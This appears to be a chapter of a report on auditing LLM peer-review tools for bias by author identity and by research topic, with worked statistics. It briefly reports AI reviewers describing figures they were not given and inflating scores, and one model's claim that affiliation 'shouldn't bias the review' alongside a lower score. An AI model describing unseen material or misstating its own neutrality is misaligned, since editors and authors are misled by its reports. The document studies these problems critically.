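A journal also needs to know whether its tool's scores depend on who wrote the paper. The usual test is an identity-swap audit, in which someone submits the same manuscript under different author names, institutions or career stages and compares the results. Researchers have run several of these audits on LLMs acting as editors or reviewers. Most found that a famous university raises the score slightly, while gender and race have smaller effects that vary between models. One audit, in transplant medicine, found that the institution had almost no effect.

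### How an identity-swap audit works

The design comes from studies of hiring, in which researchers send employers fictitious résumés under different names and count the replies. Those studies need many different résumés because an employer would notice receiving the same one repeatedly. But a tester can submit a single paper thousands of times to an LLM that keeps no memory between sessions.

A basic audit has five steps:

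1. Remove the real authors' names, institutions and acknowledgements, and leave the rest of the text alone.
2. Add an author line and vary one attribute at a time, such as the institution. Include a version with no author line.
3. Submit each version several times, because an LLM can give different scores to the same prompt.
4. Compare the scores within each paper, then average the differences across papers.
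5. Correct for multiple testing if there are many comparisons.

For step 4, suppose paper *i* gets an average score of *a*ᵢ with institution A and *b*ᵢ with institution B. The estimated effect across *n* papers is:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)

The typical chance error in *D* is roughly the standard deviation of those differences divided by √*n*. Suppose the average difference is 1 point and the standard deviation is 3. With ten papers the chance error is 0.95, so the effect could easily be due to chance. With 200 papers it is 0.21, and the effect is clear. Submitting each paper more often makes that paper's difference more precise, but it doesn't make up for having few papers.

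Step 5 matters because a test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in twenty when there is no effect. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A common remedy, Holm's correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. It stops at the first result that is no longer significant.

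An audit supports a causal claim because the tester changes only the institution and compares each paper with itself. The gaps in the *Science* records came from comparing different papers.

An audit cannot show which score is right, though. If a paper gets 7 with MIT on it and 6 with a little-known university, the model may be overrating the MIT version or underrating the other. The method also misses disparities that reach the score through the paper itself, such as the effect of unfair funding described earlier. And it is hard to change only one attribute, because a first name can suggest race, class and age as well as gender, and changing the university often changes the country too.

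### Ten papers and 402,500 responses

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, audited GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They took ten recent papers from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, on subjects from microbiology to political science, and altered the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the real authors. They presented each paper as the work of a single author with one of 40 invented names, chosen to signal gender and race. They listed the author at one of four American universities, two elite and two less prestigious ones nearby.

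In some prompts the model played an editor, scored the paper from 1 to 100 and decided whether to desk-reject it. In others it played a specialist reviewer, gave a score, wrote comments and recommended whether to reject the paper. Each of the five prompts ran 50 times for every combination of 40 names, four universities and ten papers, which made 80,000 runs per prompt. Another 500 anonymous runs per prompt brought the total to 402,500 responses.

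| Outcome | Elite university | Less prestigious university |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editor's average score | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| Reviewer's average score | 72.4 | 72.0 |
| Reviewer recommends rejection | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Editor desk-rejects | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The less prestigious affiliation lowered the editor's score by 1.0% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. Both effects are statistically significant, and the editor's score fell in the physical, biological and social sciences. The increase in recommended rejections was only just significant (p = 0.045), and desk rejections barely changed.

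The desk-rejection result is limited evidence against bias. The model never desk-rejected a paper in the physical or social sciences, and its overall rate was almost exactly one in ten under every identity. Most likely, it rejected the same biology paper nearly every time and passed the other nine papers. If so, changing the university was unlikely to change a decision. Howell and colleagues similarly note that *PNAS* had already published all ten papers, so most were far from the threshold for desk rejection. A journal that repeats the audit should use manuscripts that its editors found hard to decide on.

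Another limitation is that the many responses cover only a few papers. The published margins of error reflect variation between author names, so they are little guide to how another ten papers would have fared. With only two universities on each side of the comparison, something peculiar to one of them could explain part of the gap.

Gender and race made less difference on average. Editor scores were 0.2% lower for women and for Black authors, and neither gender nor race had a significant overall effect on rejections. But with the reviewer prompts, women fared worse than men at the less prestigious universities and better at the elite ones. Being at a less prestigious university lowered women's reviewer scores by 0.6% more than men's and raised their rate of recommended rejections by 1.6 percentage points more.

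This contrast remained significant after Holm's correction. The p-value for rejections was 0.00064, or 0.013 when multiplied by the 20 tests. Women at less prestigious universities got 0.6 percentage points more rejections than men there, and women at elite universities got 1.0 points fewer, but neither difference was significant on its own after correction, and either could be chance. The data therefore support the claim that the university mattered more for women than for men, but are weaker evidence of a penalty for women at less prestigious universities.

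Other results were no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Black authors at elite universities received rejection recommendations 1.2 percentage points more often than white authors there, but the p-value rose from 0.027 to 0.914 after correction for 40 tests.

The original version of the paper, from September 2025, stated the rejection findings more strongly. Its abstract said that papers from low-prestige institutions faced "a significantly higher risk of rejection", and it reported the result for Black authors without correction. The August 2026 revision calls most of the rejection effects fragile and bases its argument on the scores. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the stronger claim, citing the audit as evidence of "clear rejection penalties".

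Both versions also report that showing the author's identity cut recommended rejections by about a quarter. That finding depends on the 500 anonymous runs, in which the model recommended rejection 8.2% of the time, compared with 6.7% when it saw a name. The difference is significant in the main statistical model, but a simple comparison of the two rates gives a p-value of 0.22. I would put little weight on this finding, especially since it would mean that even an obscure affiliation was better than none.

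Howell and colleagues also looked for the source of the prestige effect. They asked another small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to invent CVs for the same fictional academics, 8,000 in all. The model gave academics at the elite universities an average of 39 publications and the others 15. The odds of having tenure were about 26 times as high at the elite universities, although in reality tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions. The model gave tenure to 31.1% of the women and 54.6% of the men, while the national figures are 40.8% and 53.7%.

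The stereotypes in these CVs are strong, but they are weak evidence about the reviews. The prompt stated each academic's gender, race and institutional prestige and required a doctoral university that matched the prestige level, which makes stereotyped CVs likely. The CVs and the reviews also came from different models. The CVs had wide gender and race gaps while the review scores had only tiny ones, so an association in one task may have little effect in another.

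### Hard and soft ratings

Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, tested nine models on a much larger set of papers. They used 252 submissions to the 2025 ICLR conference, half of them accepted, from 21 subfields of machine learning. They gave the model each full paper with one author's name and institution, and asked for a short, critical review and a rating from 1 to 10. Eight of the institutions were highly ranked, including MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua. The eight weaker ones included Savannah State University in the United States, the University of Rostock in Germany and the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. Each institution appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's, so each group had 16 name and institution pairs, which gave 256 comparisons per paper between the stronger and weaker institutions.

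Most comparisons ended in a tie. On the accepted papers, Ministral 8B, a small model, rated the stronger institution higher in 4.3% of comparisons and the weaker one higher in 1.5%. Whole-number ratings are too coarse to show a slight preference, so the researchers also looked at the probability of each possible rating.

Before an LLM outputs a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible one. The hard rating is the single score that it outputs, which in this audit was the most probable one. The soft rating is the average of all ten possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

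soft rating = Σ *r* × *P*(*r*), for *r* = 1 to 10

Here *P*(*r*) is the probability of rating *r*, given the paper, the author line and the comments the model has just written. An invented case shows how the two measures can differ:

| Affiliation on the paper | *P*(5) | *P*(6) | *P*(7) | Hard rating | Soft rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIT | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 6 | 6.20 |
| Savannah State | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 6 | 5.90 |

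The hard ratings tie at 6, while the soft ratings are 0.30 higher for MIT. The audit's results for accepted papers follow the same pattern. Each cell gives the percentage of comparisons the stronger institution won, then the percentage the weaker one won.

| Model | Hard ratings | Soft ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 / 1.5 | 68.6 / 26.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6 / 9.5 | 52.8 / 44.5 |
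| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 / 2.0 | 52.1 / 35.4 |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 / 5.5 | 65.3 / 29.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 / 9.4 | 53.0 / 44.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 / 9.8 | 49.8 / 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 / 1.1 | 56.8 / 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 / 7.4 | not reported |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 / 6.2 | not reported |

The stronger institutions won more often in every row. Soft ratings expose this preference in far more comparisons because they break ties that rounding creates, but they do not show that the preference is stronger than it appears in the hard ratings. Excluding ties, the stronger institutions won 74% of Ministral's comparisons on hard ratings and 72% on soft ratings. In five of the seven models with both measures, the preference was slightly more lopsided on the hard ratings. Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret the soft ratings as evidence of a hidden bias that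 the models' later training may have masked without removing, but a hidden bias isn't needed to explain these figures.

The soft results also don't measure the size of a preference, because a win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by 2 points. They are still useful to a journal because a tool that reports decimals, or ranks manuscripts by a finely graded score, will preserve small preferences that a whole-number rating hides.

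Some of the apparent effect of prestige might be an effect of country. The researchers gave each institution's authors names typical of its country, and three of the weaker institutions but none of the stronger ones are in Africa. Country probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because the authors at Savannah State had the same names as those at MIT, and Savannah State still had the lowest win rate of all 16 institutions in five of the nine models. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* notes that earlier audits had not varied prestige and country separately. A journal could do so by pairing a strong and a weak university within each country.

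The preprint of the same title (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on decisions. For four models, the researchers set a cut-off based on ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7%, then counted the decisions that changed when they added an author and institution to an anonymous paper.

| Model | Accept to reject, stronger institution | Accept to reject, weaker institution | Reject to accept, stronger institution | Reject to accept, weaker institution |
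| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 19.1% | 23.0% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 17.5% | 23.8% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 3.2% | 7.9% | 21.4% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 10.3% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 10.3% |

Any single column exaggerates the institution's effect, because adding any author line changed many decisions. The smaller DeepSeek model turned 19.1% of acceptances into rejections even when the author came from a top university. The gap between stronger and weaker institutions is a better measure of the effect. About 4 to 7 more acceptances per hundred papers became rejections when the institution was weaker, and about 2 to 6 more rejected papers per hundred were accepted when it was stronger. That is a large difference for an author near the cut-off, and how much it matters overall depends on where a journal sets that cut-off.

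### Career stage and publication record

The same researchers tested career stage by describing the author as either a senior principal investigator or an undergraduate, keeping the name and institution the same. Most ratings were again tied, but when they differed, the senior author usually received the higher one. For accepted papers from a weaker institution, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the senior author higher 46.0% of the time and the undergraduate higher 6.3% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 6.3% and zero.

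A publication record had a similar effect. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared an author with 100 publications in top venues to an author with none, GPT-4o mini gave the published author the higher rating on 52.4% of the accepted papers from a weaker institution and never did the reverse. In the main text, they report that the published author had an advantage in 20–50% of comparisons or more for every model, but their detailed results are lower for some models, ranging from 6.3% to 14.3% for Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

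An editor might consider a long publication record fair evidence that someone can run an experiment properly. But few journals list it among their criteria, and rewarding it puts every first-time author at a disadvantage.

The effect of career stage also depended on institution. On accepted papers, eight of the nine models favoured the senior author more often when the institution was weak than when it was strong. A senior title may partly make up for a weak institution, much as an elite university seemed to help women in the *PNAS* audit. If so, a journal that tests for career-stage bias only with authors from well-known universities would underestimate it.

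Some of the models' reviews commented on the institution. Gemini wrote that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", while QwQ called a Carnegie Mellon affiliation "a good sign". In another review, QwQ did not recognise Dong A University in Vietnam as a top institution and added that this "shouldn't bias the review", but it rated the paper 6, after rating the same paper 7 with an MIT affiliation. One pair of ratings could differ by chance, but editors should not take such a disclaimer as proof that the affiliation had no effect.

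### Famous names in economics

These audits used invented authors, so their results show how an author's name or university affects a model's output, but not how personal reputation does. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested reputation directly by putting famous economists' names on other people's papers.

Their methods section describes 330 papers, three from each of 110 economics journals. They prepared 27 versions of each paper: 20 with different author names, six with different institutions and one with no author information. That makes 8,910 versions, as the abstract states, but the introduction mentions 30 papers and 8,100 submissions. The named authors were five leading male economists, five leading female economists, and ten randomly generated people with no academic affiliation. Four models rated each version once, as if it had been submitted to one of the top five journals, on a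 scale from 1 (definite reject) to 6 (accept as is).

GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher when they carried the name of a famous male economist than when they carried no name. That difference is larger than the gap between its ratings of papers from the 25 best-ranked journals and papers from journals ranked 51 to 75. Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 also favoured famous economists, but Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. Random names made no detectable difference.

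Institutions had a more consistent effect. All four models gave higher ratings to papers listing MIT or Harvard, and three did so for the London School of Economics. Gemma rated papers lower than anonymous ones when they listed the University of Cape Town, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore or Chulalongkorn University in Thailand. Claude, whose ratings had not changed for famous authors, gave much lower ratings to papers listing Chulalongkorn.

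The three models that favoured famous economists rated the leading women significantly below the leading men. This could be gender bias, but the men may be better known, and the random women's names carried no penalty. Pairing men and women with similar citation counts would help separate the two explanations.

This is the closest LLM counterpart to the finance experiment in which human reviewers judged a paper under a Nobel laureate's name. The effect sizes are not comparable, because the human reviewers read an unpublished working paper, while the models were given published articles that had passed review. The institutional result matters more for most journals, since few submissions come from the world's most famous economists.

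### An audit that found almost no affiliation bias

By contrast, Shen, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, concluded that the five open models they tested were free of affiliation bias. They gave the models 200 published papers on organ transplantation and asked which quarter of the journal rankings each paper belonged in. Each model judged every paper three times, once with no affiliation, once with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as the affiliation, and once with the Walter Reed Army Institute, which came last in the ranking the researchers used. No model's answers depended significantly on the affiliation, although Qwen 2.5 came close (p = 0.054).

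That is stronger than the data allow. Adding up their counts shows how many of the 200 papers each model placed in the top half of the rankings:

| Model | No affiliation | NIH | Walter Reed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 185 | 187 | 185 |
| Mistral 7B | 155 | 167 | 163 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24 | 27 | 24 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 76 | 84 | 82 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57 | 71 | 61 |

All five models placed more papers in the top half when the affiliation was NIH than when it was Walter Reed. The gaps are small and could be chance, especially as the models all read the same papers, but they go in the direction that affiliation bias would produce. The test that Shen and colleagues used treats the three conditions as if they used different papers. Comparing each paper with itself across conditions would have made small effects easier to detect.

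Several differences between the audits could explain the remaining disagreement. The choice of model may be one, since Shen and colleagues tested only open models, four of them small. It cannot be the only one, because they also tested Llama 3.3 70B, which favoured MIT and Harvard in the economics experiment.

Institutional bias may vary by field. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier medical audit by von Wedel and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 judged 30 abstracts under 30 affiliations and its acceptance rates differed by only 1.7%, compared with 12.5% in an older study of human reviewers. But Howell and colleagues found that a less prestigious university lowered the editor's score in the biological sciences, including medicine, by about as much as in their sample overall.

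The prompts also differed. Macharla Vasu and colleagues put the author and institution directly after the title and told the model to be extremely selective. Shen and colleagues asked for a journal quartile and used a system that retrieves passages from the paper for the model to read. An affiliation might influence the model less in that set-up, though nobody has tested this.

I find the outcome measure and the choice of institutions more convincing explanations. The measure had only four categories, and Llama put 148 of the 200 anonymous papers in the same one, so a 1% change in a score would rarely move a paper into another category. In the machine-learning audit, Llama 3.1 70B also looked neutral on hard ratings, with ties in 97.2% of its comparisons on accepted papers, but it favoured the stronger institutions about two to one on soft ratings. Walter Reed is a recognised medical research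 institute, so its contrast with NIH is much milder than the contrast between MIT and a little-known university. Rerunning the same 200 papers with a 100-point score and a sharper contrast between institutions would be an easy way to test both explanations.

### Why institution counts for more than gender or race

Nearly every model favoured elite affiliations, while the effects of gender were small and inconsistent. In the machine-learning audit, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small leaned towards women's names, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite leaned towards men's names in some conditions.

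One explanation, which Howell and colleagues prefer, is that developers train models not to discriminate by gender or race, but rarely do the same for university. This fits the models that favour women, which may have overcorrected. *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* cites similar evidence from hiring, where educational prestige still influenced models after training had reduced demographic bias. None of these four audits compared a model before and after such training, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

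The strength of the signal may also matter. Including "MIT" in a prompt identifies the institution directly, while a name only suggests gender or race. In the CV experiment, where the prompt specified all of them, the gender and race gaps were large. That experiment used a different model and task, so the comparison is loose. A tester could check this by stating the author's gender in a review prompt.

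A third possibility is that the model learned a real pattern in training, since well-funded universities produce more highly cited research on average. Howell and colleagues reply that the papers in their audit were identical, so the affiliation carried no information about the work. That is true for the experimenter, but for the model an affiliation might be weak evidence about claims it cannot check, like the laureate's name in the finance experiment. I think this makes the preference more understandable but still unacceptable in a triage tool, because a sound paper should not lose points for the average record of its author's colleagues.

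Howell and colleagues also suggest that prestige matters most in fields that need expensive laboratories, because it is a better indicator there of what a team can do. Their own scores do not fit this suggestion well. The editor's penalty was largest in the social sciences, at 1.7%, compared with 1.1% in the biological sciences and 0.5% in the physical sciences.

### Newer models

The models in these four audits are old as of late 2026. GPT-4o mini, used in three of them, was small and cheap even when new. A more capable model might rely less on affiliation because it can evaluate the methods directly, but it might also contain more information about the reputations of universities and authors.

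The evidence on more recent models is mixed. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) covers eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers changed only the signs of authority attached to papers, 39.2% of the models' recommendations changed, and the changes tended to favour prestige. The most susceptible model was 2.83 times as susceptible as the least. The leading commercial models were less susceptible than the small open ones. But the models were recommending papers to read, without seeing the full text, and the prestige of the publication venue affected them more than that of the institution. A manuscript has no venue yet when it is triaged, so the effect at triage could be considerably smaller.

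*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) is closer to journal practice and reports that author identity had minimal effect on LLM reviews. But the low-prestige institutions in that audit were fictitious, so the models had no bad reputation to associate with them. The models also failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given.

A tool that gives every manuscript the same grade will pass any identity-swap audit, so equal scores mean little if the tool barely responds to a paper's content. A journal testing a current product could take about 200 of its own borderline submissions, add real institutions paired by country, and run them with the exact prompt and settings it plans to use. It should also plant serious errors in some of the manuscripts and check that their scores fall.

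## Testing for bias by topic and research method

Topical bias is a systematic tendency to score a subject or method higher or lower than a fair panel of experts would, and testers rarely have such a panel's grades. An identity-swap audit works because the tester can change the author's name and leave the rest of the manuscript alone, but changing the topic produces a different paper. If a tool scores a study of virus genomes higher than a survey of nursing students, the virus study may be the better paper.

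Researchers have found that LLMs tend to score laboratory biology above patient research and surveys, and that models differ in some of the topics they favour. Human experts share part of this pattern. They differ most clearly from the models in clinical medicine, where one model gave low scores to the kind of trials that experts graded highly.

### Comparisons that partly control for quality

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it cannot rule out |
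| --- | --- | --- |
| Topics within one journal | The journal's standards, roughly | Real differences in quality among the papers it published |
| Two models scoring the same papers | The papers and their quality | Biases that both models share |
| One model scoring abstracts, then full texts | The papers and the model | Biases that appear with both inputs |
| A tool's scores and expert grades | The papers | Biases that the experts share |

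Expert grades are the most useful benchmark if a journal can get them. For each paper, the tester subtracts the expert grade from the tool's score, then averages these differences within each topic or research method. Suppose a tool gives survey papers an average of 6.0 and laboratory papers 7.0, while experts using the same scale give them 6.2 and 6.7. The tool underrates survey papers by 0.2 and overrates laboratory papers by 0.3 relative to the experts. The experts' own gap is 0.5 points, so the other half of the tool's one-point gap is bias relative to their grades.

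### Favoured and disfavoured words in 73,489 articles

Thelwall (2026) made the first three comparisons in *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, using a single set of 73,489 articles. They came from 15 large MDPI journals in health and the life sciences, in most cases a random 5,000 per journal from 2020 to 2023. Two models that anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored each article from 1\* to 4\* using the REF's definition of quality. Each model scored every article five times from the title and abstract and five times from the full text, and Thelwall averaged each set of five.

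He then split the articles at the median score and checked, for every word, whether it was more common in the titles and abstracts of the higher or lower group. To correct for testing so many words, he used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the words it flags. These are some of the results for GPT-OSS-120B, scoring from titles and abstracts:

| Word | Higher-scoring articles containing it | Lower-scoring articles containing it |
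| --- | --- | --- |
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| genome | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| cells | 18.1% | 11.0% |
| mice | 6.2% | 2.8% |
| novel | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| hospital | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

When Thelwall sorted the articles into 25 clusters by their wording, virus studies had the highest average score and studies of Covid-19 and health had the lowest. The model seems to have scored molecular studies higher than studies of whole people, rather than scoring all virus research highly, since Covid-19 is also a viral disease.

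Some of these gaps could come from differences between journals. If *Viruses* is more selective than *Healthcare*, its papers deserve higher scores, and words about viruses will look favoured. Thelwall therefore repeated the test within each journal. "Gene" and "mice" were associated with higher scores in four journals, and "patients" and "retrospective" with lower scores in six. "Questionnaire" was associated with lower scores in only two journals and "virus" with higher scores in one, so differences between journals may explain more of those results. The samples within each journal were also smaller, which makes a real effect easier to miss.

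The within-journal results are better evidence of bias than the overall ones, but they don't prove it. Accepted papers all meet a minimum standard, and they can exceed it by different amounts. A journal that receives many excellent genetics papers and few excellent surveys will publish genetics papers that are better on average than its surveys, and an unbiased tool would score them higher.

### How strong is the link with "we"?

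The strongest association in the data was with the pronoun "we", which appeared in 35,109 articles: 55.5% of the higher-scoring ones and 39.1% of the lower-scoring ones. These figures imply that the higher group had about 38,900 articles and the lower about 34,600. The groups presumably differ in size because articles exactly at the median counted as higher.

If the word had no connection with the score, both groups would contain it at the overall rate of 47.8%. A chi-squared test measures how far the actual counts are from that expectation:

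| Group | Actual number | Expected number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher score, with "we" | 21,570 | 18,570 |
| Higher score, without "we" | 17,300 | 20,300 |
| Lower score, with "we" | 13,540 | 16,540 |
| Lower score, without "we" | 21,080 | 18,080 |

Every row is off by about 3,000, so:

χ² = Σ (actual − expected)² / expected
= 3,000²/18,570 + 3,000²/20,300 + 3,000²/16,540 + 3,000²/18,080
≈ 1,970

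The published value is 1,972.6, and the difference is due to rounding. For a single test of this type, any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

However, the chi-squared value grows with the number of articles, so even a small effect can have a large value. With the same percentages and a tenth as many articles, it would be about 197. Someone who guessed each article's group from this word alone would be right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing "higher". The test also somewhat overstates the certainty, because it treats articles as independent when one research team may have written several similar ones.

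Human experts' grades show the same association. *Terms in journal articles associating with high quality* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) compared the wording of 122,331 articles with the grades that REF experts gave them, which the REF later deleted. In many fields, phrases such as "here we show that" were associated with high grades. The researchers attribute this mainly to house style, since "we" appeared in 99% of abstracts in *Nature* and 96% in *Science*. House style cannot fully explain the LLM result, because "we" was also associated with higher scores within 11 of the 15 MDPI journals. Researchers in some specialties may write "we" more often, so this association could partly reflect topic.

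### Why disagreement between models proves bias

Comparing two models gets round the problem of unknown quality. Let *q* be the average grade that a fair panel would give to papers on some topic, and let *a* and *b* be the two models' errors on that topic. The models' average scores are then *q* + *a* and *q* + *b*, and the difference between them is:

(*q* + *a*) − (*q* + *b*) = *a* − *b*

Taking the difference between two models' scores for the same manuscripts cancels out the manuscripts' unknown quality. A model that simply gives higher scores will produce the same difference for every topic. If the difference varies between topics, at least one model must be favouring some topics over others by more than their quality justifies.

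Thelwall found that Gemma and GPT-OSS favoured different topics. Compared with Gemma, GPT-OSS gave relatively high scores to research on viruses and genomes and to articles that mention China. Gemma gave relatively high scores to research on machine learning and to randomised trials. The word "learning" appeared in 4.2% of the articles that Gemma favoured more and 2.0% of those that GPT-OSS favoured more. The models' training data may explain these differences, but neither Google nor OpenAI has published enough detail to check.

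A difference in how widely the two models spread their scores is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If GPT-OSS spread its scores more widely than Gemma, it would give a relative advantage to any topic that both models rate highly, even without preferring that topic. Studies of cells and mice would then gain this advantage too, because both models rate them highly, but neither word is among the 20 that most distinguish GPT-OSS from Gemma.

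The bigger limitation is that the method cannot detect a bias both models share. If both underrate questionnaire studies by the same amount, *a* − *b* is zero. Gemma and GPT-OSS had mostly similar preferences. Seven of Gemma's ten most favoured words were also in GPT-OSS's top ten, and both models marked down articles with "questionnaire" and "hospital". A journal that averages two models, or replaces one with the other, may keep most of the same preferences.

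The same logic applies to comparing abstracts with full texts. A paper's quality does not depend on how much of it the model reads, so if switching from abstract to full text raises scores more for some topics than others, at least one input gives biased scores. Both models scored full texts higher on average, but articles about patients gained less than others. Among the articles that Gemma rated relatively better from the abstract, 31.9% mentioned patients, compared with 22.2% of the rest. The gap for GPT-OSS was smaller but in the same direction. Full texts raised scores more for research on food with GPT-OSS, and for research on soil and crops with Gemma.

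Giving the models the full text put clinical papers at a greater disadvantage, although an editor might expect the extra evidence of careful methods to help them. Nobody knows which input produces scores closer to a fair panel's judgement, so a journal should test its tool with the input it will use. The study used medium-sized models to score published articles from one publisher, and the pattern could differ for a journal's rejected submissions or with a larger model.

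### Clinical trials and basic biology

The case for a real topical bias is strongest in clinical medicine. In *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT*, Thelwall, Jiang and Bath (2025) had GPT-4o mini score 9,872 articles that British universities had submitted to the REF's clinical medicine panel. They gave the model only titles and abstracts, and averaged five scores per article.

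Theoretical biology scored above research with patients. "Gene" appeared in 30.2% of the higher-scoring articles and 16.7% of the lower-scoring ones, while "trial" appeared in 9.5% and 24.3%. The lowest-scoring articles were mostly patient studies with negative results. In one, researchers tested a cancer drug alongside radiotherapy, found severe side effects, and concluded that the combination did not deserve further study. The paper is useful despite the disappointing result because it could spare other patients the same treatment.

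The experts seem to have preferred the opposite. In the REF word study, Thelwall and colleagues found that clinical medicine articles containing phrases such as "randomly assigned patients" and "double-blind" tended to get higher expert grades. Both studies used articles submitted to the same panel, so differences between the articles are unlikely to explain the opposite preferences.

The departments' results are consistent with this. Individual grades no longer existed when Thelwall, Jiang and Bath did their study, so they used each department's average. Leicester had the highest expert average of the 31 departments but the sixth-lowest average from the model. Warwick had the second-lowest expert average and the second-highest from the model. Leicester's articles appeared most often in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, which, like *JAMA* and *The BMJ*, got low scores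 from the model despite their high citation rates. Warwick's appeared most often in *eLife*, a general biology journal.

Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how strongly an abstract states its claims. Abstracts in the leading medical journals are dry and rarely explain why saving lives matters, while *eLife* abstracts sometimes say that a finding is new and important. The model may also have given low scores for originality to trials that are valuable because they repeat an earlier test in a new group of patients. The researchers tried a harsher prompt that also told the model to value research that directly affects human health. The correlation between its scores and the departmental averages then fell slightly, from 0.134 to 0.117.

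The experts are an imperfect standard because they could see which journal had published each article, and some of their enthusiasm may have been for the *New England Journal of Medicine* itself. Still, a medical journal that used this model for triage would risk rejecting the large trials that its field values most. A journal could test a newer model by having it score past trials and laboratory studies that the journal's editors considered equally strong.

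### Country, journal and citations

Another approach is to estimate several influences on the score at once. Thelwall and Kurt (2025), in *Research evaluation with ChatGPT*, had GPT-4o mini score the titles and abstracts of 117,650 articles from 26 fields, published in five different years between 2003 and 2023. For each field, they ran a regression, which estimates how the score changes with one factor while holding the others fixed. The factors were the publication year, the length of the title and abstract, and whether the first author came from one of the ten countries with the most publications.

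Articles by Canadian first authors scored higher than those from outside the ten countries in all 26 fields, and the difference was statistically significant in 21. Articles from most of the other large producers also tended to score higher, with India as the main exception. English-speaking countries had no clear advantage over France, Germany or Italy. Together, the factors explained 12% of the variation in scores in an average field.

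More-cited journals and more-cited articles also got higher scores in every field. The correlation between an article's score and its citations averaged about 0.24. Adding the journal's citation rate to the regression weakened some of the country associations but did not remove them.

The model was given no author names or affiliations, so unlike the effects in the identity-swap audits, the country gaps arose from the text, perhaps from the topic, the writing or the quality of the research. In Traag and Waltman's terms, the gaps may be a disparity that begins with unequal research funding, a bias against some topics or styles, or neither. Thelwall and Kurt do not claim to know which. Whatever the cause, a journal could hide authors' names and still find that its tool passes fewer papers from India.

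Average scores also differed between fields, with biochemistry, neuroscience and mathematics highest and veterinary science lowest. Thelwall and Kurt recommend dividing each score by the average for its field and year. This is sensible for a publisher that uses one tool across all its journals and is willing to assume that all fields are equally good. The adjustment would not help a clinical trial that competes with genetics papers in the same medical journal.

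Newer articles scored higher in all 26 fields. A journal that tests its tool on submissions from ten years ago may therefore find lower scores than it will get in use, and a cut-off based on those scores may be too low.

### Research areas within machine learning

Machine-learning conferences publish their reviews, so researchers can compare models with human reviewers on the same papers. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on conference papers and found that the gap between model and human ratings depended on the research area as well as the model. On papers from ICLR 2025, several models gave especially generous ratings to work on machine-learning systems, causal reasoning and neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic logic. The gaps were smaller or less consistent for neuroscience, reinforcement learning, and AI safety and fairness. The estimate for any single area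 is rough because the sample of about 300 papers from that conference was spread over its research areas.

Another study suggests a similar problem with papers on safety and fairness. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review by having LLM reviewers score 100 human-written ICLR papers. An LLM revised the rejected papers in response to the reviews and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds. A later version of the study used GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. Papers about limitations, such as the risks or unfairness of AI systems, kept getting low scores however often the LLM revised them, but human judges considered them valuable. There must have been few such papers, and "valuable" is a lower standard than "accept". Still, the result resembles the low scores for negative clinical findings. Models may be treating the failures a paper reports as flaws in the paper itself.

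*PeerCheck* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the topics of papers that human reviewers and three LLMs rated highly. Large language models and reinforcement learning were prominent topics in every list. Natural language processing appeared only in the human list, while the LLMs' lists included representation learning and in-context learning. This is weak evidence that humans and LLMs favour different topics, because the topic labels overlap. In-context learning, for example, is mostly a subject within natural language processing.

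The same study found that "theoretical" was the most common topical word in all three models' reviews, while human reviewers most often wrote "methods". Chen and colleagues conclude that LLMs overemphasise theory. That could be true, but word counts alone cannot show it, because a reviewer might use "theoretical" to praise a proof or to criticise a paper for lacking one.

### Interdisciplinary work and the mix of accepted topics

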